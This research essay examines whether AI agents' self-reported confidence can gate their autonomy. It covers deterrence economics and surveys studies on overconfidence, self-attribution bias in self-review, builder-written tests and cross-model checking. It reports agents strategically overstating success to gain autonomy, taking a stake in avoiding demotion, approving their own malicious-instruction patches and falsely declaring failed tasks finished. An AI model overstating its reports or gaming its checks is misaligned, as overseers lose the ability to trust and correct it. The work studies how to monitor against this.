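Instead of paying for honesty, an authority can punish false statements that it discovers. A party that cares only about its average payoff has no reason to make a false statement if

chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from the false statement

Suppose a manufacturer can save €200,000 by skipping a safety test and signing the declaration anyway. Inspectors examine 5% of such products, and an examination reveals the missing test 40% of the time, so the chance of detection is 2%. The penalty must be at least €10 million to cancel the expected gain from skipping the test. If the law caps it at €1 million, the chance of detection has to rise to 20%. Recall costs and lost sales count towards the penalty as well as fines.

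Law and economics has a closely related formula, which FindLaw traces to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. It sets the fine at the harm divided by the chance of detection, so a $1,000 harm with a 25% chance of detection carries a $4,000 fine. A party facing that fine goes ahead only if it would gain more than the harm it does. The inspection condition uses the gain rather than the harm because it is meant to make every false declaration unprofitable.

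Rare inspections backed by a large penalty look cheap, but they deter only a party that can pay the penalty. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses parties who can't fully pay what they owe for the harm they cause. If the manufacturer's assets are worth only €300,000, a fine of €10 million deters it no more than one of €300,000. At a 2% chance of detection, its expected loss is €6,000, against a saving of €200,000. Inspectors would have to catch two in three false declarations for the expected loss to match the saving. Shavell (2005) shows that people with too few assets to cover the harm they might cause take up risky activities too often, and examines requirements to hold assets or liability insurance as a response.

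The authority can also raise the chance of detection by back-checking, or independently remeasuring a sample of cases. A field experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat used this method.

### What could count as a penalty for an agent

An AI agent owns nothing, so by Shavell's reasoning it is judgment-proof. The closest equivalent to a fine is a low reward in training, which makes the model produce the penalised behaviour less often. The inspection condition then applies almost unchanged. If an overstated report is worth one point to the agent and graders catch one in ten, the penalty has to be at least ten points. With a smaller penalty, overstating still earns more on average than reporting accurately, so training will reinforce it.

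Once the agent is in use, the available penalties are demotion to a lower level of autonomy, replacement by another model, and a reduced score of the kind AWS applies to overconfident failures. These penalties limit the damage from an unreliable agent whether or not it responds to them, but they deter overstatement only if the agent's behaviour already depends on such consequences. A model with fixed parameters and no memory between tasks can't learn from a demotion. An agent that did act to avoid demotion would have a stake in its autonomy, which makes its reports less credible.

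The loss from a bad action therefore falls on people and companies, starting with the user, as it did with PocketOS and its customers. It reaches the developer only through a contract, a court or lost business. The developer is the party that the inspection condition can influence, because it has assets, anticipates penalties and can retrain the agent. But it will weigh the penalty against its gains from selling an agent that interrupts less, and it faces a penalty only if someone traces the harm to an overstated estimate. The judgment-proof problem returns if the developer has too little money to pay for the harm. Compulsory insurance would help in that case, and an insurer that pays for failures has its own reason to check the agent's record.

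### Overstatement without intent

An agent can overstate its chances of success without meaning to. If training rewards completed actions and the agent can complete them only by reporting at least 0.9, training will favour versions that report 0.9 more readily. The result might be an agent that believes 0.5 and reports 0.9, or one whose internal estimate has drifted up to 0.9, and the operator couldn't tell which from the number reported on any one task.

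Rewarding honesty or threatening a penalty can change the report of an agent that knows its report is wrong. An agent with a biased estimate will sincerely report the wrong number whatever the reward, so its reports need correcting against past outcomes. That correction works on a stable bias, but a strategic speaker can undo it. Farrell and Rabin note that if the employer discounts Sally's claims by some amount, she can add the same amount to what she says. Continued training can also undo the correction, even if the agent isn't strategic. If the operator raises the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 and the developer keeps rewarding completed actions, the reports are likely to drift upwards again.

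An evaluator could try to distinguish a stable bias from strategic overstatement by collecting an agent's estimates on the same tasks under two conditions, when the estimate decides whether the agent acts and when it has no effect. A stable bias should appear in both conditions, but strategic overstatement should appear mainly when the estimate affects the decision. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the agent may carry a habit from one condition into the other or recognise the test.

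A good reply to this line of argument is that an agent trained only for accuracy, for instance with the Brier reward, need not have any stake in autonomy. Human experts have salaries, relatives and property, but an agent has only the dispositions that training gives it. If it has no stake, its outside gain is zero, and the impossibility result of Wüthrich and colleagues doesn't apply, because that result concerns advisers who do have a stake.

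The reply is right that such an agent is possible. It would have to be scored on every task, including those it declined, or the gate would again reward overstatement. Nothing else in its training could reward acting, which is harder to arrange because developers train agents largely to finish tasks. A developer could instead train a separate model only to estimate the agent's chances of success, with a reward that doesn't depend on whether the agent then acts. That would remove the most direct source of bias, though the same company would still choose the training data and decide when the estimator was good enough to sell. An operator can't confirm from the agent's reports that it has no stake, since an agent with a stake could make the same reports. The evidence would have to come from the training records, which the developer holds, or from the agent's results on tasks that someone else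 has scored.

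## Experiments on agents predicting their own success

Since December 2025, several research teams have asked AI agents how likely they were to complete a task and compared the answers with the results. In most of these experiments, the estimate didn't affect whether the agent went ahead, so the agent gained nothing by exaggerating. The overconfidence the teams found therefore looks more like ordinary bias than an attempt to get permission to act, although a habit of exaggerating learned in training could look the same.

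### Coding agents before and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models from around the end of 2025 on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks with automatic pass-or-fail tests. One copy of a model attempted each task, and other copies estimated the chance that the attempt would succeed. Some saw only the task and the existing code. Others also saw the finished change, and some of those had instructions to look for bugs first. None of the estimating copies could run the tests.

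The table gives the average estimate in each condition, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average is well above the actual success rate. The errors were also mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

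The AUROC figures matter more for a gate, and at 0.51 to 0.64 they are not far above chance. In all three models, copies that had seen only the task ranked the attempts slightly better than copies that had also read the finished change. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. On a task for the web browser qutebrowser, one copy gave a 45% chance of success beforehand, because the work depended on an exact setting name that it couldn't look up. Another copy read the finished change, found the logic sound and gave 82%, but the change failed. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, though, the difference between the two conditions could be due to chance.

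All three models estimated their success on finished work more accurately when they were told to look for bugs. One change to the book catalogue Open Library failed after an ordinary reviewer had estimated an 85% chance of success. A reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that a later step would drop the new field, and estimated 25%. Looking for bugs raised the cost from 23 to 52 cents per task.

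For Gemini and Claude, the bug hunt lowered estimates more on failures than on successes, which would make the estimates better at telling the two apart, but neither result is statistically significant. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered both by almost the same amount, so the estimates became no more informative. Kaddour and colleagues got better results for that model with Platt scaling, a simple correction that fits a curve to convert stated estimates into observed success rates. It cut the calibration error, the average gap between stated and observed success among similar estimates, from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug hunt cut it only to 0.30.

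That correction would not make the agent fit to act alone. Because its AUROC is only 0.58, most of its corrected estimates would be near 35%, and almost everything would go to a person under a 95% threshold.

Kaddour and colleagues also tested whether the models were overconfident because they favoured their own work. On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own changes an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. But Gemini gave its own changes 72% and GPT's 91%, and both models overestimated both sets, so self-preference can't be the main cause. Consulting several companies' models doesn't remove the problem. Before the work began, all three models made the same forecast of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared forecasts were right. After the bug hunt, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

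### Confidence partway through a task

An agent that could tell partway through that it was failing could escalate before doing more harm, so Kaddour and colleagues collected agents' estimates of their chance of success a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each attempt. Claude Opus 4.5's average fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, and GPT-5.2-Codex's fell from 67% to 47%. These falls did little to distinguish failing attempts from successful ones, because the averages for the two groups stayed within about five points of each other. Claude's confidence dropped slightly more on attempts that later succeeded.

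Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that all the Claude Sonnet models they tested instead grew more overconfident as they worked. The researchers gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older set of software repairs, and after every tool call asked them to estimate their chance of success. The newest models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, from autumn 2025. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail. Their ability to tell the two apart therefore improved at first, but later fell below its starting point. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, did not do better than the others, though the researchers had expected them to.

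The wording of the questions may explain why the two studies disagree. Kaddour and colleagues asked a model to evaluate an agent's progress and consider signs of confusion, whereas Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent to estimate its own chance of success. Neither study tested this explanation, but if it is right, a change in stated confidence during a task reflects the prompt as much as the agent's work.

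Web research gives an agent more opportunity to change course. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had five open-weight models from late 2025 and 2026 answer 646 difficult questions by searching the web. Each model attempted every question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt, and stated its confidence at every step. Halfway through an attempt, average confidence was 77% against a success rate of 31%, and confidence separated successful attempts from failed ones with an AUROC of only 0.60. The AUROC was still below 0.70 when an attempt was 90% complete, then rose to 0.85 at the last step. Measures based on the probabilities the models assigned to their own words did worse throughout.

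Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to "path switching", in which agents abandon one line of search for another. Agents do this often, and their confidence in a line they later abandon has little to do with the final answer. On BrowseComp, one of the three sets of questions, 87% of attempts contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5. Confidence became more informative after the last switch, even among questions of similar difficulty.

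The main prompt accounts for part of this result, since Li and colleagues used it to ask how likely the next step was to turn up useful information, not whether the final answer would be right. They saw the same late rise with two other wordings, tested on one model. But both wordings were about the chance of success along the current path, so a change of path would weaken those estimates too.

Confidence was more informative partway through command-line tasks, where earlier actions stay in effect and agents switch less often. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, three models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point. This is somewhat encouraging for escalation, because early warnings matter more when an agent alters files than when it only reads web pages.

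A separate model may provide a better early warning of failure than the agent itself. Li and colleagues had GLM-5.1 read the logs of GLM-4.7, an earlier model from the same company, and look for warning signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through an attempt, the monitor's AUROC was 0.68, against 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. At the end, the agent's AUROC was 0.93 and the monitor's was 0.81. The experiment covered only one pair of models and one set of questions, but it suggests that whether the agent or a monitor predicts success better may depend on how far the attempt has progressed.

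### What a high estimate at the end is worth

The final AUROC of 0.85 is high enough to help decide which answers to review. If a person reviewed every answer with a stated confidence below 90%, they would catch 76% of the wrong answers, and 88% of the answers they reviewed would be wrong. But about 62% of all answers were wrong. Together, these averages imply that roughly a third of the answers with at least 90% confidence were also wrong, compared with at most one in ten if the stated confidence were accurate.

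Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers did much worse at the same stage, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58. A likely reason is that they had less evidence. A research agent has usually either found a page that fits all the clues or failed to find one, whereas a reviewer who can't run the code sees a plausible change whether or not it works. On Terminal-Bench, where agents run commands and read the output, the final AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.87, although the models were different.

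Evidence helps only if it is reliable and the agent checks it. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes tests that altered web tasks to make them harder. Of the six agents that worked from page text, four declared the task finished in at least 99% of the altered runs, but between 54% and 85% of the runs each declared finished had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared completion less often, in about 65% of runs, but 55% and 58% of those runs had still failed. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message and declared the task finished without checking the status of the order.

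### Whether agents act on their estimates

An agent might state a high chance of success and still act cautiously, or state a low chance and act boldly. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models nine coding contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, the same as declining them all. A model that predicted its results perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

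Over 512 such sequences, Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept about half of the contracts by the fifth one, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and made almost nothing. Every model continued to predict success more than half the time, despite failing at half the tasks. The models that increased their profits did so mostly by accepting fewer contracts, and they became little better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

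Given its own estimates, each model nevertheless made decisions that were close to the best available for someone who dislikes losses. The problem was the inaccurate estimates, so a better decision rule alone would not have fixed it. Barkan and colleagues had to turn off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate. Models that reason first might choose differently.

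*Act or Escalate?* looked instead for the threshold each model applies when it isn't given one. It tested eight models from four families, ranging from the older Mixtral 8x7B to GPT-5-mini and the 2026 Qwen3.5 models. Each model predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan, and then chose whether to implement its prediction or escalate. The prompt included an external accuracy signal, for example that a simple statistical rule was right in 91% of similar cases.

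*Act or Escalate?* varied this figure to find the accuracy at which each model escalated half of its cases. This threshold ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even with a perfect signal. The threshold for GPT-5-nano was 91%, so replacing it with GPT-5-mini could make an agent act on cases it would otherwise have escalated. No threshold is wrong in itself when the prompt gives no costs, but a business that hasn't measured its agent's threshold doesn't know how readily the agent will escalate.

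The researchers also removed the signal and inferred each model's belief about its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models' average beliefs ranged from 76% to 97%, while their average accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini appeared well calibrated on average, with a belief of 80% and an accuracy of 78%, but its errors ranged from an underestimate of 38 points on some loan decisions to an overestimate of 27 points on some judgements of toxic comments.

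Prompting helped most when it told models how bad an error was compared with an escalation and was combined with more reasoning. The researchers told models that an error was four times as bad, which means a model should act only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The table shows how often two models then made the right choice between acting and escalating.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
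|---|---|---|
| No costs given, little or no reasoning | 62% | 65% |
| Costs given | 64% | 76% |
| More reasoning | 62% | 73% |
| Costs given and more reasoning | 79% | 87% |

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, did better still. The examples showed Qwen3.5-9B how to read the accuracy from the signal, calculate the expected loss from acting and compare it with the loss from escalating. It then chose correctly in nearly 100% of cases, including film recommendations, which the training examples didn't cover.

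When the researchers removed the signal, the figure fell to about 84%. The model then made up an accuracy for itself, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the correct arithmetic on it. Even 84% overstates the model's ability, because at very high or low error costs the right choice is the same for a wide range of accuracies. At a cost ratio of four, where the exact accuracy matters, the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. Training had taught the model the decision rule but not its own accuracy, so it still needed someone else to measure that.

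### Training on final outcomes

The best counter-evidence comes from training an agent to estimate its chance of success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, as an agent doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. With every action, the agent stated its chance of eventually completing the task. Training scored each estimate against the final result, using Brier's rule or a variant. The reward covered every attempt, and the estimates had no effect on whether the agent could act.

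The calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Hathidara warns that much of the improvement came from the agent learning how rare success was. Its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only about 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts.

Training did improve discrimination, however, raising the AUROC over the first three steps of an attempt from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. An agent can improve in this way by getting better at recognising which tasks it will fail, or which of several attempts at the same task is going wrong. Hathidara measured the two abilities separately and found that the gain was almost entirely in recognising tasks. It appeared as early as the first statement, before the agent had received any feedback on its actions. For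 attempts at the same task, the AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no reliable improvement.

Training of this kind could therefore improve decisions about whether to take on a task, such as Devin's red, orange or green rating, but the ALFWorld results give no reason to expect the same for decisions about when to abandon an attempt. Of the 10% of early steps where the trained agent was most confident, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49% before training. That helps to sort tasks when only one attempt in five succeeds, but it is far below a strict threshold such as 0.95.

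In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the agent did get better at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same game, but only in the first few steps. A control experiment left it unclear whether rewarding accurate confidence had caused the gain. In ALFWorld, a model twice the size, with 14 billion parameters, improved slightly, but this could be due to chance. Hathidara also trained agents on recorded attempts in three environments, which raised the AUROC from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. In two of the three, a formula using only the step number and the length of the agent's output did at least as well.

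*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains a model to answer only those questions on which it expects to meet a target accuracy that the user states in the prompt. The paper reports the first success in training a single model to follow different targets, after earlier attempts had failed to make models distinguish them. The method would suit an operator who has worked out a threshold from costs, but it covers questions and answers, not long tasks with many actions. Training on outcomes also needs many correctly graded results. A simulation provides them automatically, but an agent working in a company may never learn that a task it reported as finished had failed.

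### Newer and larger models

These problems might disappear without special training if each generation of agents were better at judging itself. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from 2026, with two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, on command-line tasks. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with extra training for this kind of work. Each model estimated its chance of success from the instructions alone, and 32 attempts per task showed how often it succeeded. The table covers TBLite, the easier set of tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, the harder one.

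| Model | TBLite: predicted | TBLite: actual | Terminal-Bench 2.1: predicted | Terminal-Bench 2.1: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |

GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 to 15 points, Tmax-9B by 22 to 24, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. But on TBLite the three models made similar predictions, and the more capable models were less overconfident mainly because they succeeded more often. A model that always predicts about 80% will look better calibrated as it becomes more capable, even if it gets no better at predicting its own success. All three models lowered their predictions on the harder tasks, but not by enough to keep their overconfidence from growing slightly.

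The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the estimates, supports this reading. Lower scores are better, and GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 on TBLite. It would have scored 0.20 if it had given its average success rate of 73% as the estimate for every task. The two small models also scored worse than they would have by always giving their own averages. For all three models, a record of past results would have been a better guide than their task-by-task forecasts.

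Individual tasks show how little a single estimate can reveal. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another, Qwen3.5-9B sensibly predicted an 18% chance and succeeded once in 32 attempts, but when it reviewed those attempts, it rated 31 of them as successes. Larger size did help with reviewing. When each model chose the most promising of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B on TBLite, GLM-5.2 chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with about 55% for the small models and the 42% expected from random choice.

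Other comparisons across models show no general trend. On 1,140 short Python tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that overconfidence fell and discrimination tended to rise as Claude models became more capable, but found no such pattern among GPT or Llama models. *Act or Escalate?* found that a larger model could be either more or less overconfident than a smaller one in the same family. Among Li and colleagues' five models, the largest, Kimi K2.6, had the best AUROC halfway through a task and the worst at the end.

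*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) examines how accurately models describe their own behaviour, rather than how well they predict their success. Across twelve model entries, more capable models tended to describe themselves more accurately, but with so few entries the pattern could be chance. On sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, some models rated themselves highly in exactly the cases where they did badly.

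The most recent model in these experiments was highly capable but poor at predicting its own success. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). They later excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was faulty. For the other 87, the model's average estimate was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, with computer-checked proofs. Its Brier score of 0.35 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by estimating 50% every time.

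The model's ranking of the conjectures was more useful. The AUROC was 0.71, and the model solved six of the 26 conjectures it had rated at 70% or higher, compared with three of the other 61. A mathematician with limited time would do well to start with the highest-rated conjectures. The AUROC is imprecise because it rests on nine successes in one field, some of which shared a method of proof. It also excludes every problem the model had rated below 50%.

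Some of the overconfidence probably came from letting the model choose the problems. Its estimates err in both directions, so the problems where it gives itself a high chance of success will include many where that estimate is too high. The same selection occurs when an agent acts alone only if its confidence passes a threshold. The agent may therefore be more overconfident on those actions than a test on a random sample of tasks would suggest, so an outside evaluator needs to grade the cases that passed the threshold as well as a general sample.

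## Experiments on agents judging their own work

An agent that overrates its own work may be bad at judging that kind of work, no matter who did it. Researchers can only test whether authorship affects the agent's rating by keeping the work the same and changing who appears to have done it.

### The same patch as one's own work and as fresh material

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. In the main coding test, a model wrote a patch (a code change) for a real software issue, and automatic tests showed whether the patch worked. The model then rated how correct the patch was in three formats: in the same response as the patch, in reply to a follow-up question in the same conversation, or in a new conversation where the user's message presented the patch like any other code to review.

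GPT-5's ratings of its own patches separated working from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99 when it saw the patches as new material. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when GPT-5 rated a patch in answer to a follow-up question, and to 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same response that produced it. A failing patch outranked a working one in about 1% of pairs when the patches appeared as new material and 11% when GPT-5 rated them in the same response. GPT-5 inflated its ratings more for failing patches than for working ones, so raising the threshold for accepting a patch would not be enough to correct for the inflation.

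Khullar and colleagues call this self-attribution bias. It depends on where the patch appears in the conversation, not on whether the model is told it wrote the patch. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written a patch usually moved its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated the security risk of its own code, the bias persisted with both a small and a large allowance for hidden reasoning.

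The bias was much weaker when a model rated work it hadn't done. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the two self-attributing formats, as though it had written them, and its AUROC was 0.99 in both. This can mislead developers, who often test a checker on a fixed set of examples that people or other models wrote. A checker might score 0.99 on such a set and 0.89 on its own work, and a threshold based on the test would let through more failing patches than the developer expected.

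Other tests covered unsafe actions, such as introducing security weaknesses or disclosing confidential information. In one setting, presenting a patch as a model's own work made the model five times as likely to approve it, even though the patch followed a malicious instruction hidden in the code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a disclosure at 9 or 10 out of 10 when it was presented as new material, but at 0 when it was presented as the model's own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

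These were short exchanges with models from 2024 and 2025, and not every model showed the bias on every task. The AUROC of 0.99 is far above the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers reached on finished work from a different set of tasks, so the size of the fall may differ on other tasks. But the results are consistent on self-preference. Kaddour and colleagues gave the finished changes to separate copies of a model, which may be why they found that self-preference wasn't the main cause of overconfidence.

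Moving the work into a new conversation before asking the model to judge it is an easy remedy for this bias. But developers have a reason to ask in the same conversation, since a follow-up question is simpler to build and can reuse processing that the model has already done. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a separate checker.

### Tests that the builder writes

Coding agents also judge their work by writing tests for it. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, argue that these tests aren't independent evidence, even if they all pass. An agent that keeps repairing its program until the tests pass has an incentive to satisfy the tests, whether or not the program does what the user wanted. If the agent misread the specification, its program and tests will share the misreading, so the error won't make a test fail. Even an agent that read the specification correctly will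 test only the behaviour it thought of, so a later change could break something else without failing a test.

Sion and April propose five principles for separating the builder from the verifier:

- Nothing the builder produces, including its tests, counts as evidence on its own. They call this "no self-certification".
- The builder sees reproducible examples of failure but never the verifier's tests, so it can't tailor the program to them.
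- The verifier writes its first tests from the specification and freezes them before it sees the program.
- The verifier demonstrates faults but doesn't repair them, because a verifier that makes repairs becomes a second builder.
- The final report states what remains unverified, and a person decides whether to release the software.

They also adapt three kinds of independence from IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying software. Technical independence means the verifier doesn't share the builder's conversation, reasoning or files, and may also run on a different model. Managerial independence means the builder's workflow doesn't start, configure or stop the verifier. Incentive independence means the verifier gains nothing from the builder's success. An agent that calls a fresh copy of itself gets some technical independence but no managerial independence, since it decides when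 to call the copy and what to show it.

Their experiment tested only technical independence. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services (one for documents and payments, one for room booking and one for equipment loans) and wrote tests for them. A fresh copy of the same model then wrote tests from the specification, read the program and added more tests. GPT-5.5, from another provider, did the same job separately. The researchers ran each set of tests on 46 versions of the services, each with one planted fault, and repeated the whole process five times. They registered their two main hypotheses before starting.

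| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults found | Correct programs blocked, of 15 | Blocked after a correction to the test software |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85% | 0 | 0 |
| A fresh copy of the same model | 95% | 14 | 8 |
| A model from another provider | 85% | 4 | 0 |

The fresh copy had a higher detection rate than the builder on 11 faults and a lower one on one fault, and the two tied on the other 34. The difference came mainly from behaviour that the builder had programmed correctly but not tested. In the payment service, for instance, a key stops a repeated request from charging a customer twice, and the specification ties that key to the user. One planted fault tied the key to the login session instead. Another made the same change to the markers used for paging through a list of documents. Over five runs, the builder's tests never caught either fault, while the fresh copy's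 tests caught them six times out of a possible ten.

GPT-5.5 did no better than the builder and worse than the fresh copy. The fresh copy had a higher detection rate than GPT-5.5 on 13 faults and a lower rate on none. Sion and April conclude that using a reviewer with a separate context strengthened the evidence more than using a different model.

That conclusion rests on a small study. The fresh copy found only 12 more faults than the builder, and on the equipment service both found the same 14 of 15 faults in every run. The fresh copy also used about 126,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) beyond what the builder had used, so its advantage may come partly from the extra work. GPT-5.5 used about 70,000. Because the study tested only one model from each provider, it can't distinguish the effect of provider from that of ability or thoroughness.

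If the fresh copy's tests had been used as a release gate, they would have blocked 14 of the builder's 15 final programs, even though all 15 were correct. Many of these false alarms came from a defect in the researchers' own software, which couldn't run one common kind of test and reported it as a failure. A builder exposed the defect by objecting to the results. With the defect corrected, the gate would still have blocked eight programs. Fewer than 1% of the fresh copy's tests were wrong, but a single wrong test is enough to block a release. The study couldn't measure how often the gate would stop a faulty program, because the builder never produced one.

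### Whether the checker should be a different model

*VeriHarness* (2026) gives some reasons why a fresh copy of a model can find things the original missed, even though both have the same knowledge and habits. A copy acting as verifier can focus on one claim at a time, and it can look up a source or redo a calculation that the original had no reason to question. A copy that only rereads the answer gets fewer of these advantages, because they come from new work and new evidence.

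*When Does a Second Model Help?* found no significant benefit from a fresh session alone. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of its own work containing 150 planted errors, and it did about as well in the original session as in a new one. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57% of the errors, compared with 43% for two fresh reviews by Claude. But this pair didn't significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. The records are also weak, because the same-model reviews survive only as transcriptions and the author excluded one run whose results might not have been genuine model output.

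*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows the reviewer's ability more clearly. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. A reviewer that couldn't run the programs then returned each one either unchanged or corrected. The table shows how many of the final programs passed.

| Author of the draft | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
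|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 made Claude's drafts worse, fixing three failing programs but breaking thirteen working ones. This shows that using a different model as the reviewer isn't enough to guarantee improvement, and it is a good argument for the rule that verifiers shouldn't make repairs. GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts by 13 points, so self-review can sometimes help.

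*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for using a different model as the checker. The study compared 37 open models on nine sets of questions and measured how much more often accepted answers were right than answers overall. For example, if a model answers 60% of questions correctly and 75% of its accepted answers are correct, the gain is 15 points. Gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked itself. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to those of the model they were checking.

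Self-checking was still weak in that study even though the checkers had a clean context, seeing only the question and the answer. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from rechecking their own answers. One likely reason is that they already check themselves while working, since 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions contained phrases such as "let me check".

Lu and colleagues' result is broader than Sion and April's, but it concerns questions with definite answers, not agents that write tests and run software. The experiments support starting with a fresh context, which removes a known bias and takes little extra effort. A different model is worth adding if it is at least as capable as the first, since a weaker one may only add its own mistakes.

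### Why separate programs fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority. The system should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide whether radar signals justified launching an interceptor missile.

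In a million tests, 23 of the 27 programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and programs from different universities failed together. Several students made the same mistakes in geometry, such as checking for only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not hold for other programs. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the two researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

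Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents, using models from several companies and three programming languages. At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many agents had drawn the wrong circle around three points, and this mistake appeared in all three languages.

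Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million tests, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419. But in each language there were also exactly 419 inputs on which at least two programs failed together. Voting appears to have removed the faults that only one program had and left the shared one, which a majority vote can't detect.

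In a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared solutions by 12 models to 224 problems. Voting among five solutions from a mix of models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% for five solutions from one model. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed, where a second opinion would be most useful. Changing the instructions to a model made almost no difference, so asking the same model to play a sceptical reviewer is unlikely to make its errors independent.

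Models also share errors of judgement. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, though the comparison is rough.

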